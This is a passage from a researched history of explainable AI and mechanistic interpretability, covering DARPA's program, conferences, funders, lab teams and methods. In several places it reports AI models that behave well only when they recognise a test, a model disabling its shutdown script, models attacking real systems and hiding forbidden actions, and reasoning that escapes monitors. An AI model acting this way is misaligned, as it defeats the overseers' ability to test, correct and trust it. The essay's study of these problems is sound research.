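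With ANSR, DARPA approached trust through system design, requesting proposals for algorithms that deeply integrate machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. Turek suggested in 2024 that such hybrids might be easier to inspect than language models. This revives one of the XAI program's three strategies, building models that people can understand directly, though ANSR's stated goal was robust and trustworthy systems.

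### A conference of its own

The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence first met in Lisbon in July 2023, about two years after DARPA's program ended, and is the clearest sign that research in the field could continue without the agency's funding.

| Year | Place and dates | Submissions | Full papers | Volumes of proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lisbon, July 26–28 | 220 | 94 | 3 |
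| 2024 | Valletta, July 17–19 | 204 | 95 | 4 |
| 2025 | Istanbul, July 9–11 | 224 | 96 | 5 |

The fourth conference was scheduled for July 1–3, 2026, in Fortaleza, Brazil, according to ATB, a German agricultural research institute. The organizers planned to publish its proceedings that September or October, according to the call for papers distributed by GDR IASIS, a French research network.

The conference accepted only two more full papers in 2025 than in 2023, although the number of volumes makes its growth look faster. Submissions fell in 2024 and then recovered. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025) contains the 96 papers from the Istanbul meeting, which also had 32 posters on work in progress, seven demonstrations and 14 proposals by doctoral students (Biecek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, *Preface*). The figures for full papers show a stable community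 large enough to support an annual meeting, but publication counts from elsewhere are needed to show growth.

The conference also suggests that the field's center had moved toward Europe. American organizations led all of DARPA's teams, but in 2025, 44 of the 45 people on the committee that reviewed the conference's posters and demonstrations worked at European institutions. The other worked at Rutgers University–Camden. Organizers often recruit reviewers they know, so the committee is better evidence of the organizers' network than of where most explainable AI researchers worked. Still, people outside DARPA's original circle were running one of the field's main venues.

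The call for papers, *xAI 2023*, attributed the growth of explainable AI to the complexity of models built from data and the legal requirements imposed by parliaments, rather than beginning with DARPA.

Smaller meetings continued to appear. Those planned for 2026 included a symposium on explainability and transparency that followed one held in 2022 (XTAI-2026's *Call for Papers*), a separate conference called EXPLAINS, and a three-day workshop in Denmark on the philosophy of explainable AI, announced by Aarhus University. The philosophers organizing the Danish workshop, five years after DARPA's program ended, had presumably found enough colleagues interested in the subject, although a call for papers shows only that someone wanted to hold a meeting.

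### Who paid afterwards

Margaret Burnett's group at Oregon State University, which had been part of DARPA's program, was still running experiments on explanations in 2025. Hamid and colleagues credit grants from the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Agriculture, so the group had found civilian funding for the same kind of work.

European governments had also started funding the subject. In 2019, the European Research Council began funding a project on explaining AI decisions, led by Fosca Giannotti. In July 2021, the German Research Foundation began funding a center at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, with about €14 million for the first four years. The center studies how people and machines work out explanations together in conversation, which is close to the interest of DARPA's psychology team.

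Averaged over four years, the German grant was worth about €3.5 million a year, while DARPA's program spent $17.4 million in fiscal 2018. The field could continue without a single funder replacing DARPA. The World Conference also earns money from attendees. In 2026 it charged participants without a paper €660 to €800, and students less.

This patchwork is safer than one large program, because a single agency can no longer end most of the work by changing its priorities. But nobody now has DARPA's power to make machine-learning researchers and psychologists work together, or to require a dozen teams to test their systems on people.

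### New subjects

DARPA's test problems came from intelligence analysis and military autonomy. The World Conference has focused more on civilian uses. Its 2023 proceedings had a section on finance, cybersecurity and health care, and in 2025 Guidotti and colleagues included one on finance and the law. *Call for Papers* (Casalino, 2025) announced a special session on explainable AI methods in health care at the 2026 IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence.

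These uses call for different kinds of explanation. A doctor may want to know which part of a scan influenced a diagnosis. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change, while the bank's regulator wants to know whether thousands of decisions follow an unlawful pattern. In 2024, Turek similarly distinguished explaining one decision to a user from explaining a pattern of decisions to policymakers.

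The conference also gave more room to studies of users, with sections on human-centered explanation in both the first and last volumes of its 2025 proceedings. This continued an interest DARPA had promoted. The section titles do not show how many of the papers tested anything on people.

Generative AI became its own topic in the proceedings, with a section on generative explainable AI in 2024 and one on what happens when generative AI "meets" explainable AI in 2025. Language models complicated the subject because they can explain their own answers fluently, whether or not the explanation is true. Some researchers therefore turned to the models' internals. One of the *Accepted Papers* at the XIR Workshop, which is about explaining search systems, starts from "mechanistic probes" of language models that rank documents. Methods from mechanistic interpretability were thus reaching a workshop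 still named for explainability.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

While DARPA's program was still running, Cynthia Rudin argued that much of it was a mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin reproduced the program's "notional" graph of accuracy against explainability and called it fictional. Rudin wrote that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income.

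Her second argument is that any post-hoc explanation simpler than the original model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it, so there would be no need for the original. If an explanation of a loan model is wrong for one applicant in ten, a rejected applicant can't tell whether it is wrong for them.

Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret and can involve more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a model that consists of a few rules about age, sex and number of previous offenses and predicts new arrests about as accurately. A defendant could check those facts against the record. With COMPAS, a typing mistake in one of the inputs could raise the score without anybody noticing.

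This argument is strong for loan and court decisions, where the facts fit in a table, but weaker for images and text, because a short list of rules isn't enough to interpret a chest scan or answer a question about a contract. Rudin pointed to neural networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with examples from training, which makes some of their reasoning visible. Nobody has a comparable substitute for a large language model, so a hospital or court must either use a model it cannot fully understand or do without one.

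Defenders of post-hoc explanation can also reply that it doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. Whether an approximate explanation is acceptable depends on whether the person receiving it can check it. Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding poisoned classifiers helps a developer notice a hidden trigger, and the developer can then confirm the suspicion by other means. An applicant who receives a false reason for a refusal has no such way to check it.

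Another reply is that people do no better. Turek pointed to evidence from neuroscience that humans invent explanations of their own behavior after the fact. That evidence is a reason to be realistic about human decision-makers, but it hardly justifies accepting the same fault in a machine that makes thousands of decisions a day.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schemmer and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments. People given an AI system's predictions and explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people given only the predictions. This suggests that the benefit came from the predictions rather than the explanations.

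Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured the differences with a statistic called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In other words, people often overruled good advice or followed bad advice. Explanations are supposed to prevent both mistakes, but they made no significant difference to the result.

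These averages combine very different tasks and kinds of explanation. The experiment by Hamid and colleagues shows how an explanation can both help and mislead the same people. Participants watched an AI play a larger version of tic-tac-toe and tried 17 times to predict its next move. About half saw the original explanations, and the others saw a revised version that included the AI's five highest-rated moves from its previous turn.

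The researchers measured how far off each prediction was:

error = |score of the AI's move − score of the predicted move|

A move's score is the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. If the AI chose a move with a score of 40, guessing a move with a score of 38 is an error of 2, and guessing one with a score of −10 is an error of 50. The two groups differed on only one of the 17 predictions when guesses were marked right or wrong, but differed visibly on six when guesses were measured by the size of their error.

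The list helped on three of those six because the game was continuing as before. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and participants who trusted the old list did worse. More than a third of the people who saw the list praised it in their comments.

Turek said that DARPA's program had found an anchoring bias in which users tended to trust an AI too much if their first experiences with it went well, and too little if they went badly. He suggested designing a sequence of early interactions to give people a realistic idea of the system. If that works, training users before their first real decision could help more than giving them an explanation with every later one.

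### Why survival does not settle DARPA's role

Researchers kept working on explainable AI after DARPA's program ended in 2021, despite weak evidence of its usefulness. This counts against the claim that the field depended on DARPA's funding.

The field's survival is much weaker evidence of how it began. Turek told CSIS that DARPA sometimes invests to create a research community where it sees a gap, and that everyone at the agency is "on a clock". A community founded this way is supposed to continue after the program ends, so the same conferences and grants would exist whether DARPA successfully founded the field or academics would have built it anyway.

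The workshops and papers that came before DARPA's contracts are better evidence on that point. Turek claimed only that the program had helped advance the research community, and he said a lot of work remained.

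## How much does the field depend on company research teams?

Explainable AI ended up with many modest funders, while mechanistic interpretability has been more concentrated in a few companies. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic named it and set much of its early agenda, and those two companies and Google DeepMind scaled up its most popular tool. Industry led the second wave in that sense, but many researchers work elsewhere and can study any model whose weights are public. They depend on the companies most for questions about the newest models, whose internals only the developers can examine.

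### Three company teams

Anthropic's team began with people who had worked on the Circuits thread at OpenAI, including Olah, who helped found Anthropic. Anthropic says the team's recent projects include training Claude models to translate their own internal activity into readable text and studying internal "thoughts" that never appear in a model's output.

OpenAI's effort has been less steady. In June 2024 it published a large study of the features inside GPT-4 by its "superalignment" team, which it had dissolved the month before. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had spent months discussing acquiring or partnering with the interpretability startup Goodfire. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied curve detectors at OpenAI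 before leaving, so a deal could help the company regain expertise it had lost.

Neel Nanda, who previously worked at Anthropic, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team released sparse autoencoders that anyone can use, and later argued that researchers had put too much effort into them.

The companies rarely publish the size of these teams, so the teams' yearly growth is hard to establish. Eight people signed the Google DeepMind team's main statement of its aims in 2025. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, put the whole field at hundreds of researchers, up from a handful five years earlier. More than 600 people attended the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS in 2025, according to ICML. Attendance is a poor measure of the number of researchers, but these figures suggest that company employees are a minority.

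Company teams also work closely with outside researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had lead authors at Apollo Research, a safety organization, and its co-authors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. By the end of that year, Chughtai was one of eight co-authors on the Google DeepMind statement. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also give companies first claim on people other organizations trained.

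### What a company can supply

A company's most important advantage is access to a model before anyone else can use it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example for their own work. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The new model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one, so the tests were measuring its ability to recognize them.

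Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the same kind of change that Tripathy and Buckmann made to their mortgage model. With recognition partly suppressed, the model showed misaligned behavior in about 8% of cases. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the suppression was incomplete and changing a model's activity can have side effects. But the experiment showed that the 0% was unreliable before the model was released, when a university could not have run the test.

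Outsiders can run the same kind of experiment on open models, but they can't tell how far the results apply to closed ones. In November 2026 Goodfire reported that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters (2026) wrote in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether this applies to models with unpublished designs, but thought some of it probably would.

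Companies also have computing power and engineers, and they sometimes share the results. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in the middle of a model affects the words it is likely to produce, and uses this to list the concepts the model is representing. The estimate is an average over many positions in a text, and some of those positions are very noisy. A project in Anthropic's fellowship program improved the lens by sorting the activity into clusters, making a separate estimate for each, and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. It also borrowed an idea from a variant posted on the forum LessWrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced the release of the code, the finished lenses and a demonstration on Qwen, an open Chinese model. Students outside Anthropic can now use the method, though not on Claude.

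### Sparse autoencoders: a company tool and its users

The sparse autoencoder is the clearest case of companies taking a method further than others could afford to. Its purpose is to separate the several meanings that one neuron may have. It turns a model's activity *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, then tries to rebuild the activity from that list:

*z* = max(0, *Ex* + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

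Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *c* and *b* to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. If training goes well, a sentence about a court case might activate one feature for legal language and a few others, while thousands stay at zero. Later versions limit the number of active features in other ways.

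Anthropic made the method popular with *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, and within a year all three companies had scaled it up.

| Date | Company | Model studied | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | A language model with a single layer | More than 4,000, from 512 neurons |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million |
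| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, an open model | More than 30 million, in over 400 autoencoders |

The last row is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released for free. Making it took about 15% of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activity, enough to fill roughly 20,000 one-terabyte disks. Few university groups could have made it themselves. After its release, they could download an autoencoder for almost any layer of the model and start work the same day, or browse its features on the public website Neuronpedia.

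The idea behind sparse autoencoders came from outside the companies. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1996 research on sparse coding, which represented each image with a small number of active elements. Sharkey and other researchers outside the frontier labs applied sparse autoencoders to small language models and posted their paper a few weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity*. Some outsiders also trained their own autoencoders instead of using the companies', as Heap and colleagues did for their experiment with random models. The companies scaled the method up, which produced the evidence that persuaded many people to work on it.

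The large numbers of features made that evidence look more conclusive than it was. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activity with its autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features may still describe the model correctly in many respects, but the missing part could be what matters in a particular case.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

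Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the team reported that the autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks and that it would give them lower priority.

One of its tests was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team trained one classifier on a few autoencoder features and another on the model's raw activity, then tried both on kinds of request that were not in the training data, such as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The classifier trained on autoencoder features did worse on these requests. The researchers had expected it to do better, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data. Autoencoders also did poorly at "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

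Nanda and colleagues later wrote that the team had made significant tactical errors. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the model's activity at a given level of sparsity. Zero error would have been a clear success, but nobody knew how small a nonzero error had to be before the features were trustworthy. New designs kept improving the scores for six months, but this did little to show whether the features could be trusted.

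Nanda and colleagues still recommended autoencoders for finding things researchers weren't looking for. Researchers had already used them to find, for example, signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person, and a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. For a researcher who already knows what to look for, the team thought it better to build a dataset of examples and use a simpler method. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, for instance, autoencoders did no better than the plain steering described above.

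*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the broader change on December 1, 2025, but dated it to the previous year. The team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It would instead choose problems that mattered for the safety of very advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real problem. For example, to work on detecting hidden goals in future models, researchers might try to uncover a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a current one. The post advised researchers to set a time limit when exploring an idea out of curiosity, and the team aimed to know within two weeks whether a direction was working.

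The post also recommended trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and had been told that it would be shut down before finishing. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its internal workings, and found that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

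Nanda and colleagues said that this was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but they considered the label unimportant. It still matters for the history of the field, because one of the field's leading teams had decided that mechanistic interpretability was no longer the best use of its time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda had already said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

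### Anthropic's change of direction

In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic a goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*: by 2027, interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team was now concentrating on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had historically focused on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact, but a complete account had proved difficult. As at Google DeepMind, the change began before it was announced, and Anthropic's priorities had been shifting for a year.

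Lindsey gave two main reasons the need was urgent. First, reading what a model writes was becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, models had done or attempted real damage, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted, and its written output might not reveal this.

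The first reason is also a problem for Google DeepMind's advice. Its shutdown investigation worked because Gemini's confusion was visible in what it wrote. If newer models write out less of their reasoning, researchers will more often need to examine internal activity, and only the companies can do that for the most capable models. Simpler methods seemed likely to make outsiders less dependent on the labs, but that advantage may not last.

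Lindsey's team still planned to do basic research on how models think and how training generalizes, but at several levels of detail rather than only through the smallest components. It was also making progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

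### The case for more ambitious aims

Both changes were based on the judgment that partial understanding was already useful and complete understanding was still far off. Critics replied that if researchers accept this too early, they may never find out how much understanding was possible.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the Google DeepMind post that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are hard to foresee. He gave the example of Newton, who could not have explained in advance how a theory of mechanics would change the world, and would have found it even harder if he had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. Ngo worried that younger researchers would give up on trying to understand intelligence before they knew it was an option.

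Nanda and colleagues conceded that this might be true, and said their own team disagreed about how much basic research to do. They wanted some of the field to continue with it, but their argument was about what the next researcher should work on. They argued that many people enter interpretability because they enjoy puzzles, so curiosity-driven work was likely to attract more than its share of effort without encouragement. Another commenter replied to Ngo that most progress in the world comes from small improvements.

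A second objection concerns the tests. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and that pragmatic researchers then have to compete with methods that need fewer and use only inputs and outputs. The projects that continue are those that do better in this comparison, whether or not they improved anyone's understanding. The essay's example is tools that turn internal activity into text. Users can't trace which part of the activity led to a particular sentence, and the tools may describe thoughts that the model never had. They could therefore be both poor explanations and unsafe monitors.

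Nanda and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they warned that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching models that openly write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives strategically. They also pointed out that a proxy task can measure understanding directly, as when researchers search for a hidden goal without knowing what it is. Lindsey's team used a looser version of the approach, exploring a question freely and using objective tasks mainly to check the answer at the end.

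The pragmatic case is convincing for a company that is about to release a model and has found that its safety tests no longer work. It is weaker as advice to the whole field. A lab has a particular advantage on problems that need access to its newest models, but reverse engineering a small open model does not require a frontier lab, and a university can wait longer for results. However, students often take their topics from the labs they hope to join.

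### Anchors that can move

These events can be read as showing that companies have been reliable supporters of the field. DARPA's XAI program had a planned end date from the start, but the research teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. When the teams' most prominent method produced disappointing results, both companies kept the teams and gave them new problems. Selling a product may even help, because a company whose models malfunction has a lasting reason to pay people who can find out why.

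Research also continued after the labs changed direction. In 2026, researchers were still testing and criticizing sparse autoencoders, and Goodfire returned to studying individual neurons. A third mechanistic interpretability workshop took place at ICML that year. Its organizers designed it around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, which they treated as unresolved.

But the subject of that debate shows how much influence the labs had. "Pragmatic interpretability" soon became its own category in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), and Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six research orientations. In August 2025, Anthropic and Goodfire also invited academic and industry researchers to a meeting on the next five years of interpretability. In a discussion paper for that meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability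 research*, Potts (2025) welcomed the field's rapid technical progress but said that people in it were used to skepticism or outright dismissal. Researchers in that position pay close attention when a leading team changes its mind.

Dan Hendrycks, a longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, wrote in response to the Google DeepMind post that the disappointing outcome had been foreseeable, and blamed what he called a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. This is unfair to the many researchers who had published criticisms, including some who worked with Olah's methods. But he identifies a real risk that a few respected people could direct hundreds of others toward one technique before anyone has shown that it works.

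Having several companies in the field protects against this less than it might seem. Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the post appeared, with Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that had influenced him. Lindsey had commented on a draft of the post, and announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later. Both teams may be right, but they read each other's work, hire from the same community and face the same pressure from rapidly improving models, so their priorities are likely to shift together.

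Outsiders can replace some of what they would lose. They can train autoencoders on open models, pay for modest amounts of computing and pursue questions the companies have dropped, but they cannot repeat an investigation of a closed model. When Anthropic uses interpretability to explain why Claude attacked a real system, only Anthropic, which built the model, can examine its internal activity. The explanation may be accurate, but other researchers would need the weights, or recordings of that activity, to check it.

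## What was built outside the companies

Mechanistic interpretability also grew through online groups, training programs and academic workshops. People at universities and nonprofits ran most of these, and newcomers could join without working at a frontier lab. Lab employees took part too, often as the best-known speakers.

### How newcomers entered

Between 2021 and 2023, people who wanted to learn the subject mostly had to look online. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a reading group on the chat service Discord and a Slack workspace for open-source research. Students at many elite universities could also join societies that met over meals to discuss interpretability and the risk of human extinction.

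Some forum posts became standard tools. In 2020 a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist described the logit lens, which shows what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. Normally, the model turns the activity of its last layer into a probability for each possible next word. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

*p* = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*))

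Here *h* is the activity at the chosen layer, "norm" rescales it, *U* gives every word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "Paris" might be unlikely at layer 10 and the top prediction at layer 20, which suggests that the layers between supplied the answer. The method needs no extra training, so anyone who can run the model can use it. Mechanistic researchers came to use it widely. It shows where a prediction becomes readable but not what produced it, so critics object that its causal explanation is largely incomplete. Anthropic's Jacobian lens of 2026 has a similar purpose.

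Other posts suggested what beginners could work on. Neel Nanda published a list of more than 200 research ideas, and Alignment Jam (2023) pointed participants to it for a 48-hour hackathon that January, with Nanda as a speaker. *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, aimed to introduce a mixed audience to the field quickly and warned that the entire project might be doomed. A newcomer could pick a problem, try it on a small model over a weekend and post the result without a supervisor.

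MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, offered longer training with experienced mentors. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key entry point since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, that year's program had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. It began with four weeks of remote training, followed by eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension.

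About a fifth of MATS's 2023 research projects were on mechanistic interpretability. If the projects were similar in size, about 12 fellows worked on the subject, more than the eight people who signed the Google DeepMind team's statement of aims in 2025. By then the summer program had grown to 98 fellows and 57 mentors (MATS's *Summer 2025*), but these totals cover all of its AI safety research. According to MATS, one fellow from the 2024 program co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

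Free teaching materials and software also contributed significantly to the field's rapid growth, according to ICML (2024). Its examples include the ARENA coding tutorials and TransformerLens, a software package by Nanda and Joseph Bloom. TransformerLens lets researchers read or replace the activity of any component of a language model in a few lines of code. With it, a beginner could try activation patching, the technique behind the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum experiment, in an afternoon.

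### From an invited meeting to a crowded workshop

One of the community's first large meetings, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as invitation-only, took place at MIT on May 6 and 7, 2023. The registration form, *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*, offered help with travel and hotel costs. The speakers included established language researchers and people from AI safety. Omohundro's talk, *Provably Safe AGI* (2023), was about using mathematical proof to keep advanced AI safe, which has little to do with finding circuits.

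The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in Vienna on July 27, 2024, and anyone could submit a paper. The organizers received 143 submissions and accepted 93 (65%). They wrote that industry and academia were pursuing relatively separate lines of work, with slightly different notation and terminology, and said they wanted to bring the two together.

They also asked whether mechanistic methods could beat simpler ones in a "fair fight" on a real task. Eight months later, Google DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse in several such comparisons. Nanda was one of the workshop's organizers, so the question came partly from insiders, but the workshop gave other researchers a place to work on it. One paper that received an honorable mention tested sparse autoencoders on models of board games, where researchers can check the features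 against the known position of every piece.

| Date | Meeting | Place | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6–7, 2023 | MIT conference | MIT | By invitation |
| July 27, 2024 | First academic workshop | ICML, Vienna | 143 submissions, 93 accepted |
| August 19, 2024 | First New England workshop | Northeastern University | 21 posters |
| June 2025 | First vision workshop | CVPR | Papers in the conference's workshop proceedings |
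| August 22, 2025 | Second New England workshop | Northeastern University | Four invited and four student talks |
| December 7, 2025 | Second academic workshop | NeurIPS, San Diego | 320 submissions, over 600 attendees |
| July 2026 | Third academic workshop | ICML, Seoul | 801 submissions, about 200 places for posters in the room |
| August 14, 2026 | Third New England workshop | Boston University | Over 100 submissions, nearly 300 attendees |

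The room in Seoul had space for only about 200 posters, so the organizers accepted other papers that met their standard as virtual posters.

Submissions to the main workshop rose more than fivefold in two years, but this exaggerates the field's growth because AI tools had made papers much easier to produce. The organizers rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because their abstracts were incomprehensible or they cited blatantly fabricated references. The share of papers with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and those papers tended to contain more AI-generated text than average. Researchers also risked little by submitting, since the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS.

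The workshop's place on the program is better evidence of its standing. ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44. Neu and Paquette (2026) write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they chose the workshops themselves, without outside reviewers, and that some of the final choices reflected their own scientific taste. They also considered whether to let a group repeat its workshop or give another group a turn.

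BlackboxNLP, the language researchers' workshop, grew much more slowly. It received 75 submissions for its first edition in 2018, according to Alishahi and colleagues, and 99 in 2025, of which the organizers accepted 28 as full papers and 26 as extended abstracts (BlackboxNLP, 2025). The mechanistic workshop at NeurIPS received more than three times as many submissions in 2025. This fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's view that the newcomers made interpretability popular, even where their methods were not new.

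### Regional and specialist meetings

The New England series is the clearest example of a meeting that universities organized for themselves. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) invited academic and industry researchers but particularly encouraged graduate students at the region's universities to submit. Of the 21 posters it listed, 20 had a presenter from a university or medical school. The series was not limited to language models, since one poster was about simulated agents that track smells through the air.

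It also brought together people who had disagreed about whether the field was new. Yonatan Belinkov of BlackboxNLP spoke on a panel at the first meeting. Jacob Andreas, who had joked in 2023 about the annual reinvention of probing, joined the senior program committee for the second (NEMI (2025)). Saphra was on the committee for the third (NEMI (2026)). This is better evidence that the communities were mixing than a change in a paper's title, because these researchers helped choose what the workshop presented.

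The third meeting drew people from California, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). A recurring theme was whether interpretability counts as a science, and a panel of local professors discussed what the field could do for the natural sciences.

The workshop at CVPR focused on vision, while most interpretability research by 2025 was about language models. In their funding proposal on Manifund, a website where people apply for charitable grants, the organizers wrote that they knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference. They thought language researchers had paid more attention to the subject because companies were already dealing with safety problems in language models.

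CVPR's 2025 workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* was meant to go beyond traditional explainable AI, but its proposed speakers included Trevor Darrell and Antonio Torralba, senior researchers who had both worked on teams in DARPA's XAI program. The workshop's papers include one on generating medical images and another on how altering a picture changes a model's internal representation of it.

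### Who organized the workshops

This table counts the organizers of six meetings, excluding support staff, by the employers they or the workshops listed. The NeurIPS count uses the 12 names in the official NeurIPS program, and the CVPR count uses the names in the funding proposal.

| Meeting | Organizers | Company only | Company and university | Neither role at a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
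| New England 2024 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVPR 2025 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| New England 2025 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| New England 2026 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | **50** | **4** | **3** | **43** |

The meetings had 50 organizer positions, and several people helped organize more than one meeting. People with no listed company role held 43 of the positions. Nobody on the organizer lists worked at Anthropic or OpenAI.

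Most of the organizers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2024 worked outside companies. Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, and Mor Geva was a professor at Tel Aviv University and a visiting researcher at Google. The others were Fazl Barez of Oxford, Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Atticus Geiger of a small research group called Pr(Ai)²R.

Five of these seven returned for NeurIPS in 2025. The newcomers included Martin Wattenberg, who worked at both Harvard and Google DeepMind, and Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 study of saliency maps and then founded the startup Guide Labs. Others came from Harvard, Northeastern, Imperial College London and the nonprofit FAR.AI. Andrew Lee of Harvard, one of the newcomers, proposed the 2026 workshop with Iván Arcuschin Moreno.

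All but one of the New England organizers came from four Boston-area universities: Northeastern, MIT, Harvard and Boston University. The exception, Jannik Brinkmann, was at the University of Mannheim in Germany. David Bau of Northeastern was a senior organizer of the first two meetings. Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT was the primary organizer of the CVPR event, working with colleagues from Berkeley, Oxford, Northeastern and Adobe.

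Companies were more prominent among the keynote speakers. NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) lists three: Chris Olah of Anthropic, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the nonprofit Transluce. Kim had also been part of the earlier wave, as a co-founder of the ICML interpretability workshops in 2016.

Research authorship is more evenly spread than keynote talks. The first 21 people listed on the field review by Sharkey and colleagues included five at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, six at the nonprofit Apollo Research and three at MIT. Others were at organizations including EleutherAI, FAR.AI, Decode Research and MATS. At least one of the 21 joined Anthropic only after doing the work, so affiliations can overstate a company's contribution.

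### Money and shared equipment

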